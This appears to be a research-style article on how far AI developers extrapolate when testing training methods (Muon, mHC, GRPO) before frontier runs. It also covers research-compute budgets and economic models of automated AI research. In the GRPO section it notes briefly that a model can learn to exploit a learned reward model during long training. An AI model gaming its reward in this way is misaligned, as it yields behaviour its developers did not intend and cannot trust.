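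The first change was to add weight decay, because some weights and layer outputs otherwise grew too large for the chips' 16-bit number format to represent precisely. Liu and colleagues trained a model of 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. Plain Muon learned faster at first, so a shorter run would have favoured it, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both plain Muon and AdamW.

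The second change corrected the size of Muon's updates. Muon replaces the averaged gradient with UVᵀ, and for a matrix with A rows and B columns, the squares of the entries in UVᵀ add up to the smaller of A and B. Dividing by the number of entries, A × B, and taking the square root gives the typical size of an entry:

typical update = 1/√max(A, B)

Updates are therefore about 0.032 for a matrix whose longer side is 1,000 and about 0.008 for one whose longer side is 16,000. Larger models have larger matrices, so a learning rate that suits a small model makes some parts of a large one learn too slowly. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which cancels the effect of shape and brings the updates close to AdamW's usual size. They could then reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.

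With both changes in place, they compared Muon with AdamW on five dense models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They searched for good AdamW settings and used the same ones for Muon. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, which made it about 1.9 times as compute-efficient. This is much higher than the 1.1 times that Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion parameters.

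The largest of these runs took about 3.5×10^20 FLOP. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP. It also trained a copy with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2×10^22 FLOP. At that point in training, the Muon-trained Moonlight was well ahead on a coding test (37.2 against 29.3), about level on a test of general knowledge (60.4 against 60.2) and behind on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (43.2 against 45.3).

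The fitted curves for the five dense models imply that Muon's gain declines slowly with scale. The loss is 2.506 × C^(−0.052) with Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) with AdamW. These give realistic losses if C is in petaFLOP/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64×10^19 FLOP. For a Muon run of compute C, the gain is then:

gain = (2.608/2.506)^(1/0.054) × C^(0.052/0.054 − 1) ≈ 2.09 × C^(−0.037)

That is 2.0 for the largest dense model, 1.6 for Moonlight and 1.4 at 10^25 FLOP. The decline is about 8% per order of magnitude, though rounding in the published exponents alone could make it anything from 4% to 12%. This rough extrapolation suggests Muon was still worth using at the larger size.

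Moonshot next used Muon to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. In an intermediate test with 9 billion active parameters, attention scores grew past 1,000, the kind of instability that Wortsman and colleagues studied. The team added a rule called QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights when the scores pass a limit, and reported that the full run had no loss spikes.

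DeepSeek then adopted Muon for most of the parameters in its 2026 flagship, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek didn't need QK-Clip because its new attention design lets it normalize queries and keys directly. But it changed how Muon calculates UVᵀ, using ten approximation steps instead of Moonshot's five, although Moonshot had tried ten and found no benefit.

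| Run using Muon | Date | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over previous row (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | October 2024 | 124 million | A few billion | At most 2×10^19 | – |
| Largest dense comparison | February 2025 | 1.5 billion | 39 billion | 3.5×10^20 | At least 1.2 |
| Moonlight | February 2025 | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.0×10^23 | 2.5 |
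| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 | 0.5 |

Kimi K2's training run was at least 5.2 orders of magnitude larger than the first test and 1.5 orders larger than the last test of known size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run was at least 5.7 orders larger than the first test. The last published test before it was Kimi K2, which was half an order of magnitude smaller, but a different company ran it on a different architecture. DeepSeek presumably ran its own tests, but its report doesn't give their size.

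### Hyper-connections

The publicly known jump in scale was larger for hyper-connections. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running signal that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections replace this stream with several parallel ones, usually four, and a small learned matrix mixes them at each layer. The layers stay the same size, so the method adds very little computation.

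Researchers at ByteDance introduced the idea in *Hyper-Connections* (2024). Using four streams lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average perplexity (the exponential of its loss) over 11 text collections from 14.23 to 13.83, a reduction in loss of about 0.03. With one stream, the method made the model slightly worse. Training each of these models on 500 billion tokens took about 3×10^21 FLOP. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text, using about 2×10^22 FLOP.

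When DeepSeek used the method to train a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters, the loss jumped suddenly about 12,000 steps into a 50,000-step run (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *mHC*). The researchers traced the jump to the mixing matrices. A signal passing through the network is multiplied by one matrix after another, and nothing in the original design keeps the product near 1. In this model, the combined matrices amplified some signals by up to 3,000 times.

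Small amplifications at each step can produce this. The model has 30 layers, each with two sublayers, so a signal can pass through 60 matrices. If each matrix amplified the signal by 14%, it would grow roughly 3,000-fold. At the same rate, it would grow only about 25-fold in a 12-layer model like the smallest in DeepSeek's tests. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model was about as deep and trained smoothly.

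DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, requires every mixing matrix to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each add up to 1. The matrix can then move signal between streams but can't change the average. Multiplying two such matrices gives another with the same property, so this holds at any depth. The training program enforces the constraint approximately, by rescaling the rows and columns in turn 20 times. The largest amplification fell from 3,000 to about 1.6.

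The 27-billion-parameter model with mHC finished with a loss 0.021 below the baseline's. Even the unstable version beat the baseline on all eight benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at final scores could have accepted the unstable version and then had a much larger training run fail.

The largest published test of mHC used a model with 27 billion parameters, of which 4.1 billion are active, trained on 262 billion tokens, for a total of 6.5×10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 60 times as many total parameters but used about 1,500 times as much compute, so parameter count understates the gap. In compute, the gap from this test is 3.2 orders of magnitude, and the gap from the first test, ByteDance's 1-billion-parameter model, is 3.5. Counting the unconstrained 7-billion-parameter run as the last test would reduce the last-test gap from 3.2 to 2.7.

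On the published evidence, the guess is wrong for mHC by at least a factor of five. But Xie and colleagues also say that in-house large-scale training confirmed their results. They don't give the size of that training, which could have been a trial run for DeepSeek-V4 or an early part of the actual run. A single unpublished run of 10^23 FLOP would bring the gap within two orders of magnitude.

### GRPO

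Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward. To score an answer, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from that answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO uses the group's average in place of the second model that earlier methods usually trained to predict the expected reward.

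DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model. The GRPO training used about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 answers to each and at most 1,024 tokens per answer, so one pass through the questions involved up to 9.4 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, checking it against a reference copy of the model takes another 2, and training on it takes 6. One pass therefore took at most about 7×10^20 FLOP.

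DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the project's first large reasoning model, by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. The company later reported that this took about 101,000 H800 GPU-hours. At 10% to 30% of the chips' peak speed, that is between 4×10^22 and 1.1×10^23 FLOP. This is around two orders of magnitude more compute than the first test, in DeepSeekMath, or somewhat more if most of the answers in that test were much shorter than the length limit.

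Between DeepSeekMath and R1, the limit on answer length rose from about a thousand tokens to tens of thousands. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek replaced DeepSeekMath's learned reward model with simple rules, such as checking the final answer, because a model can learn to exploit a learned reward during a long training run. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained the final R1 on a small set of well-written examples.

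The difference in compute between GRPO's last test and R1-Zero's training is unknown. DeepSeek had already used GRPO in DeepSeek-V2's final training in 2024, and it has said that promising results with a 30-billion-parameter model gave it the confidence to train R1-Zero. It has not published the compute for the 30-billion-parameter test or for R1-Zero. If the test model was dense, it used almost as much compute per token as R1-Zero, so the difference depends mostly on how long the test ran.

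### The previous flagship as a test

A developer learns from its last big model as well as from experiments. If a method worked in one flagship model and the developer keeps it for the next, the gap between the tested scale and the new scale is only the growth between the two generations.

DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, using about 1.0×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 followed seven months later and used 3.4×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 already had multi-head latent attention and the DeepSeekMoE design, so reusing them in DeepSeek-V3 meant scaling them up by only about half an order of magnitude in compute. The step from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about the same size. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that multi-token prediction was kept unchanged because it had already been validated in DeepSeek-V3.

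The step in training compute can be larger. Meta used grouped-query attention in its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which took about 8×10^23 FLOP, and then in Llama 3 405B, which took 1.7 orders of magnitude more compute than the Llama 2 model and 4.3 more than the experiments that introduced the method. Frontier training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a developer that kept pace and released a flagship every two years would take steps of about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

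A flagship run shows that training with a new method is stable and gives a good model, but not how much compute the method saves. The developer trains the model once, with many changes at the same time, and has no equally large model without the method to compare it with. A proper comparison takes a lot of compute. Moonshot trained its AdamW copy of Moonlight for only about a fifth of the full run, even though Moonlight was a fairly small model.

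A developer can also test a change by adding it to a flagship model it has already trained. DeepSeek did this in 2025 when it added sparse attention to an existing model of the V3 family and continued training for about 940 billion tokens. That took roughly 2×10^23 FLOP, or 1.7 orders of magnitude less than was used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses a further development of the same idea. The test used a full-sized model without the compute of a full-sized run, but it couldn't show whether a model trained with the new attention from an early stage would do as well.

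### Do published tests fall within two orders of magnitude?

The previous-flagship argument doesn't apply to a method's first use in a flagship, when the developer takes the larger risk. DeepSeek published its tests for several such decisions. Before choosing latent attention for DeepSeek-V2, it trained a model with about 21 billion active parameters on 420 billion tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, it tested multi-token prediction on 540 billion tokens and 8-bit arithmetic on about 900 billion, both with models about the size of DeepSeek-V2.

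| Method | Adopting run | Largest earlier published run with the method (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2 | 5×10^22 | 1.3 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | DeepSeek-V3 | 1×10^23 | 1.5 |
| Multi-token prediction | DeepSeek-V3 | 7×10^22 | 1.7 |
| Muon | Kimi K2 | 1×10^23 | 1.5 |
| Muon | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3×10^24 | 0.5 |
| mHC | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.5×10^21 | 3.2 |

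Five of the six gaps are below two, and in the exception the developer mentions a larger test without giving details. The commenter's guess looks about right for these companies. For both DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek tested models close to the final size but stopped training after a small fraction of the tokens, so it could catch problems that come from a model's size more easily than ones that appear late in training.

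These six decisions are a small sample, though, and they come from two Chinese companies that publish unusually detailed reports. All five methods worked well enough to be used in a released model. Both companies also work below the largest scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 1.7 orders of magnitude less compute than Grok 4, and the largest published test of mHC used 4.9 orders less than Grok 4. A developer that followed the two-orders rule for a run the size of Grok 4 would need a test of 5×10^24 FLOP, which is more than all of DeepSeek-V3's training. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, that test would cost about $5 million. A developer could afford that for a few important changes but not for every idea on a long list.

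### Failures in large runs

Even a test within two orders of magnitude of full scale can miss problems. DeepSeek had repeated loss spikes while training the V4 models, and restoring an earlier saved version of the model helped only temporarily. *DeepSeek-V4* links the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the method of assigning tokens to experts seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies. One limits the values inside the activation function, mostly to between −10 and 10. The other chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, which breaks the feedback between that choice and the rest of the network. This second remedy makes training about 20% slower, so the system switches it on only for a while after a spike. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works. It doesn't blame Muon or mHC for the spikes. Mixture-of-experts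 layers had already been used in two flagship models, but previous use at a third of the compute had not ruled out the problem.

GRPO has a more disputed record. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that it was unstable in very large models and could make them collapse irreversibly. The team found the problem especially severe in mixture-of-experts models, because each update changes which experts process a given token. It proposed a replacement that scores whole answers instead of single tokens. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model far larger than some of those that Qwen found unstable, and it used GRPO again for DeepSeek-V4. The instability therefore seems to depend on details of the setup as well as on scale.

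The best-known possible failure is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters and was still in training when Meta announced it in April 2025. At 30 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 5×10^25 FLOP. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and Meta never released it.

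That July, the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed several technical decisions. One was a form of attention that splits long texts into blocks, which the firm said left the model with blind spots at the block boundaries. Another was a change partway through the run in how the model assigned tokens to experts. The firm also said Meta had made some changes to the model without testing them properly.

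The sourcing for this account is weak. The newspaper relied on unnamed people, SemiAnalysis published no training curves, and Meta has not given a technical explanation. If SemiAnalysis is right, Behemoth is partly an example of skipped tests rather than of a method that passed small tests and then failed. Poor data and disagreements within the company may also have contributed.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a method that clearly helped in small tests and then made a flagship model worse. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because developers can miss a lost gain much more easily than an unstable run. If a method saved 30% of the compute in tests but nothing in the final run, the developer would still get a good model, and would discover the loss only by training a second model without the method.

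## What can outsiders learn about closed developers' experiments?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish much less about their tests than DeepSeek and Moonshot do, so outsiders have to rely on research papers, interviews, leaked documents and company accounts. From these sources, they can roughly estimate how much compute a closed developer uses for research, but not how the developer divides it between small and large tests.

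### What papers and open-model reports leave out

Papers mostly describe ideas that worked, which makes success rates look much higher than they are. If a laboratory tries 50 ideas and publishes the five that held up in larger runs, readers see five successes and no failures, although the true success rate was 10%. Selective publication distorts first-test gaps less, though unreported early trials make them look too small. A closed developer also has reason to keep its best methods secret, so its papers may reveal little about the recipe it uses in its largest runs.

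Reports on open models describe whole recipes and sometimes what went wrong, but their developers mostly work below the frontier, and it's hard to say which way this biases the last-test gap. A company that is behind can skip some large tests by adopting a method someone else has already used in a large run, as DeepSeek did with Muon. That would make its gap larger than a leader's. But a test at 1% of full size costs a leader far more, so a leader might do such tests for a smaller share of its ideas. At the same cost per FLOP, the test that costs $5 million for a run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $95,000 for one the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

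### What OpenAI staff said about GPT-4.5

Interviews can reveal more about what closed companies do, but employees choose what to discuss and usually leave out the numbers. Douglas, for example, described testing ideas at several sizes without giving any figures.

In 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team discussed the project in a recorded conversation. According to Deciphr's summary of the recording, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the team prepared with extensive planning and "derisking runs", a common name for trial runs that prepare for a final run. OpenAI would want derisking runs because, as Paino remarked, some ideas disappoint in large runs.

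OpenAI also had new infrastructure to test. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack as GPT-4 (the stack is the system that runs the training). Testing infrastructure takes many chips but not necessarily much time. Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. One day on the whole cluster would have tested the hardware at full size with only 0.6% to 1.1% of the final run's compute. A month on a tenth of the cluster would have used 1.8% to 3.3%, and would have better tested whether a new algorithm keeps its advantage late in training. Either could be called a large derisking run, so outsiders can't tell from the term how far OpenAI had to extrapolate.

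Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology that GPT-4.5 was at the "next order of magnitude". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, any method that OpenAI carried over unchanged from GPT-4 had a last-test gap of about one order of magnitude. The gap for new methods is harder to estimate. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) mentions "new supervision techniques", but that phrase is too vague for outsiders to look up earlier tests of them.

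### How much compute goes to research?

Outsiders can sometimes estimate what a closed developer spends on research compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from documents that the company had shared with investors and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that the accounts spread the cost over that time. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies that OpenAI's actual research compute in 2024 cost $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gave a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D) compute.

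Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over roughly the year to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, at about $400 million if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the running time and the rental price. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

The guess about amortization has little effect on this share, which would be 12% if spread over one year and 8% over three. The cost of GPT-4.5 matters more, because at the top of all three ranges its final run would have cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of R&D compute spending. The documents also date from September 2024, so their figures for the last three months of the year were projections.

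Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. They compared each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, because developers pay for compute well before a release. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

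| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

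The last column is an upper limit on what these companies spent on testing algorithms, because the money also paid for generating synthetic training data, basic research and training models they never released. A dollar of research also buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or wait for the next run.

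### Does the 1:3 ratio contradict this?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. This seems at first to be incompatible with Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves about nine times as much for other R&D as for final training runs.

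The two probably rest on the same figures, because $1 billion of research and $3 billion of training give exactly 1:3. They differ in what "training" covers. Spending the whole $3 billion on final runs would be six times Epoch AI's estimate for all the models in question, so OpenAI's training category more likely includes trial runs and models it never released. Because the documents don't define the category, Epoch AI combined it with research.

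Someone who takes 1:3 as the ratio of experiments to final runs would conclude that OpenAI had 33 cents for experiments for every dollar of final training. Epoch AI's figures allow for up to $9.40, which would pay for about 28 times as many tests of a given size.

### Figures for 2025 and 2026

Newer figures are larger but no more detailed. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with its *Form S-1* (2026), the document US companies must submit before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million to free access to its Claude models. The rest, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from an estimated $1.2 billion a year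 earlier.

That would pay for about 12 training runs as expensive as Grok 4's in six months. But the amount also covers Anthropic's final runs and its employees' use of Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

TechSpot reports, based on leaked accounts, that OpenAI's total R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, with $10.59 billion of the 2025 total going to Microsoft. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* says the Microsoft payment was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models, but this is a guess, and "training" could again include experiments. The payment is close to the $9 billion that Epoch AI had cited as the projection for R&D compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has also committed to spend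 about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but that includes compute for serving users.

The 2024 ratio may no longer hold. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that the total used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. If so, OpenAI's research compute grew, and an outsider who estimated it from the size of the final run would have wrongly concluded that it fell.

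### From a budget to experiment sizes

A developer might have research compute worth five final training runs, a plausible figure for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's R&D compute outside the final runs cost $4.5 billion, about 11 times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. If half of that paid for experiments, it would cover five to six runs at GPT-4.5's cost, or fewer after allowing for idle chips.

Five final runs' worth of compute pays for 500 experiments at 1/100 of full size or 50,000 at 1/10,000. It also pays for any mixture in which the sizes, as fractions of the final run, add up to five. All four of these invented developers use exactly that much:

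| Developer | Runs at 1/10,000 | Runs at 1/100 | Runs at 1/10 | Gap from the largest test (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 49,900 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 5,000 | 450 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 1 |

Developers A and B differ in only 0.2% of their compute, yet A has to extrapolate a hundred times further than B. No outside estimate of spending is nearly accurate enough to tell them apart. Knowing the number of experiments wouldn't help much, because A ran 50,000 and B ran 49,901.

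B and C have the same gap but very different evidence. C could have tested hundreds of changes separately at 1/100 of full size. B did only one run at that size, presumably with all its changes combined, so it couldn't measure what each change contributed. If B left a change out of that run, the gap for that change is four.

Given their budgets, none of these developers could have done more than 50 runs at 1/10 of the final run's compute, or taken more than about 450 ideas up a three-step ladder to 1/100. If a developer adopts 30 changes, testing each of them once at 1/100 takes as much compute as 0.3 final runs, or 6% of the research compute. So a developer with OpenAI's resources could easily test every change it adopts at 1/100 of the final run's compute or more, but outsiders can't tell from spending figures whether it does.

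### What an outsider would need to know

To measure the last-test gap, an outsider needs the sizes of the runs on the developer's ladder, along with which changes each run included. The pass rate at each size would show whether the larger tests catch mistakes that the smaller ones miss, and the number of changes dropped after a large trial would show how many mistakes get through the ladder. A developer could disclose all this in a short table. The numbers here are invented:

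| Size of test, relative to the final run | Changes tested | Changes kept | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1/1,000 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 1/100 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 1/10, all changes together | 45 | 42 | 93% |

For the 42 changes that reach the final run, the last-test gap is one order of magnitude, or two if only separate tests of each change count. Of the 60 changes that passed at 1/1,000 scale, 15 failed at 1/100, so a developer that stopped testing at 1/1,000 would have put 15 bad changes into its trial run. If 59 of the 60 had passed at 1/100, the smaller experiments would have been nearly as good a guide.

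The developer would have to apply the same standard at every size, since a stricter one at 1/100 would lower the pass rate even if no gain had shrunk. It would also have to say why it dropped the last three changes, because the table would not show whether a change made training unstable, lost its gain or was too slow on the full cluster. Only the first two reasons would be evidence about how algorithms behave at larger scale. The developer could do all this without naming an algorithm or revealing the size of its final run, because the table gives every size as a fraction of that run.

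## How does experiment size enter models of AI research?

Developers don't publish the sizes of their tests, so forecasters of AI progress have to assume them. They usually do this with a production function, an equation from economics that relates a process's inputs to its output. In AI research, the inputs are labour (the thinking, planning and coding, by people or AI systems) and compute for experiments. The output is the pace at which algorithms improve.

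### Labour, compute and the speed limit

Most forecasters use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is research compute and L is labour, all relative to today, so Y is 1 when K and L are both 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

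If σ is above 1 (ρ above 0), labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1 (ρ below 0), they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can achieve. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so each doubling of labour speeds up progress by the same factor, without limit.

If compute and labour are complements (ρ is negative) and compute stays at 1, adding labour can raise the pace of progress only up to a ceiling. L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 2^5 = 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and 2^2.5, or about 6 times, at ρ = −0.4. The table shows how quickly progress approaches the ceiling.

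| Labour relative to today | Pace at ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | Pace at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Pace at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.5× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.9× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000× | 5.5× | 20× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | No limit |

Tom Davidson works through these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve algorithms at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed. Sceptics had taken the value −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and machinery was about 0.7. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of about 2 to 100.

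Davidson thinks the right value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while a forecast of automated research has to cover changes of a thousandfold or more. Factories also have no clear equivalent of learning the same thing from a smaller experiment. He adds that the exact value within his range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high, since the table already shows a threefold difference at three orders of magnitude.

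### From chips to near-frontier experiments

A critic of the CES argument pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would now be so scarce that extra chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. Davidson found this persuasive against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute, but weaker against a model whose second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because each such experiment now takes more compute.

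Whitfill and Wu estimated both kinds of model. In their frontier-experiments version, the number of useful experiments a company can run is:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The ratio in brackets is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute could support. The factor x is the number of smaller experiments that researchers can run in place of one full-size run and still learn what they need. If they can extrapolate reliably from 1/1,000 of full size, x is 1,000. The logarithm of x therefore gives the gap between experiment size and full size in orders of magnitude. For the ratio, the last column below uses Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is a third of training compute.

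| Smallest informative experiment | Gap (orders of magnitude) | x | Useful experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1/100 | 2 | 100 | 33 |
| 1/1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1/10,000,000 | 7 | 10,000,000 | 3.3 million |

The value of x depends on the smallest experiment researchers can use to tell whether a method will work at full size. This is not strictly the same as either the first-test gap or the last-test gap. It is closer to the last-test gap, though a cautious developer may run a larger final test than it needs. A single value of x is also a simplification, because developers use small runs to reject ideas and larger ones to confirm them.

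The value of x matters a great deal if AI systems can raise it. In the frontier-experiments version, the ceiling on progress is α^(1/ρ) multiplied by the number of useful experiments relative to today. If better experimental design lets researchers use runs a tenth as large, they can run ten times as many experiments with the same chips, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 rises from about 6 to about 57. Widening the gap by one order of magnitude therefore raises the ceiling more than moving ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 does.

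Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess in *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, that the ability to run smaller experiments will give a speed-up of 1.2 to 2 times once AI systems can do all the coding, and another 1.5 to 3 times once they match the best researchers. If those speed-ups equal the compute saved per experiment, they widen the gap between experiments and frontier scale by 0.3 to 0.8 orders of magnitude in total. But these guesses may be too high, because multiplying them by the other factors in the forecast gives a 417-fold speed-up, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reject as too high.

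### Two estimates that disagree

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what companies buy. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy more compute per researcher, and the increase should be larger the more easily it can replace labour with compute. In the model, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour, compute per researcher rises by a factor of 10^σ.

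The study's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI's list of models, and chip prices from cloud rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where available and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the years listed for the four companies add up to 25.

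With raw research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. A wider standard error that allows for unreliable data is 0.42, so the 95% range extends up to about 0.7, the same elasticity as in manufacturing.

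An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper per FLOP and a company's largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. Wages and headcount stay the same, and research compute grows in proportion to training compute. Each researcher then has 100 times as much compute after a tenfold fall in its price, so the raw-compute version gives σ = 2. But an experiment at 1% of full size now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per researcher despite the higher price, so the frontier-experiments version gives σ = 0.

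The choice between the two versions is therefore largely a choice about experiment size. The raw-compute version implicitly assumes that a useful experiment always takes the same number of FLOP, so the gap between experiments and frontier runs widens by one order of magnitude each time frontier compute grows tenfold. The frontier-experiments version assumes that a useful experiment is always the same fraction of a frontier run, so the gap never changes. Barnett's trend for experiments that introduce new methods lies in between, at about 0.4 orders of magnitude per tenfold growth. However, that trend is for first tests, and the tests that developers rely on before adopting a method may have grown faster.

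### What happens if x changes?

The estimate of σ doesn't depend on whether x is 100 or 1,000, as long as x stays constant. σ is the slope of the fitted line, and a constant x only shifts that line up or down. So the data can't show how large the gap is.

A change in x could distort the estimate. If researchers' extrapolation improved between 2014 and 2024, the statistical model could count some of the effect of that improvement as a response to prices. The direction of the error depends on how closely the improvement followed prices and training compute, which nobody has measured.

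The assumption of a constant x matters even more for forecasts. Whitfill and Wu point out that it implies AI systems are no better at extrapolating than people. If σ were zero, labour would help only by increasing the number of useful experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could do this by raising x or by making frontier runs smaller, for example by using better algorithms to train an equally capable model with less compute.

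### The trouble with the 1:3 ratio

Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they applied OpenAI's reported 1:3 ratio for 2024 to every company in every year. As the previous section explained, that ratio probably doesn't reflect the split between experiments and final runs even at OpenAI in 2024.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is especially damaging to the frontier-experiments version. It fixes E at x/3, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect the model is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong".

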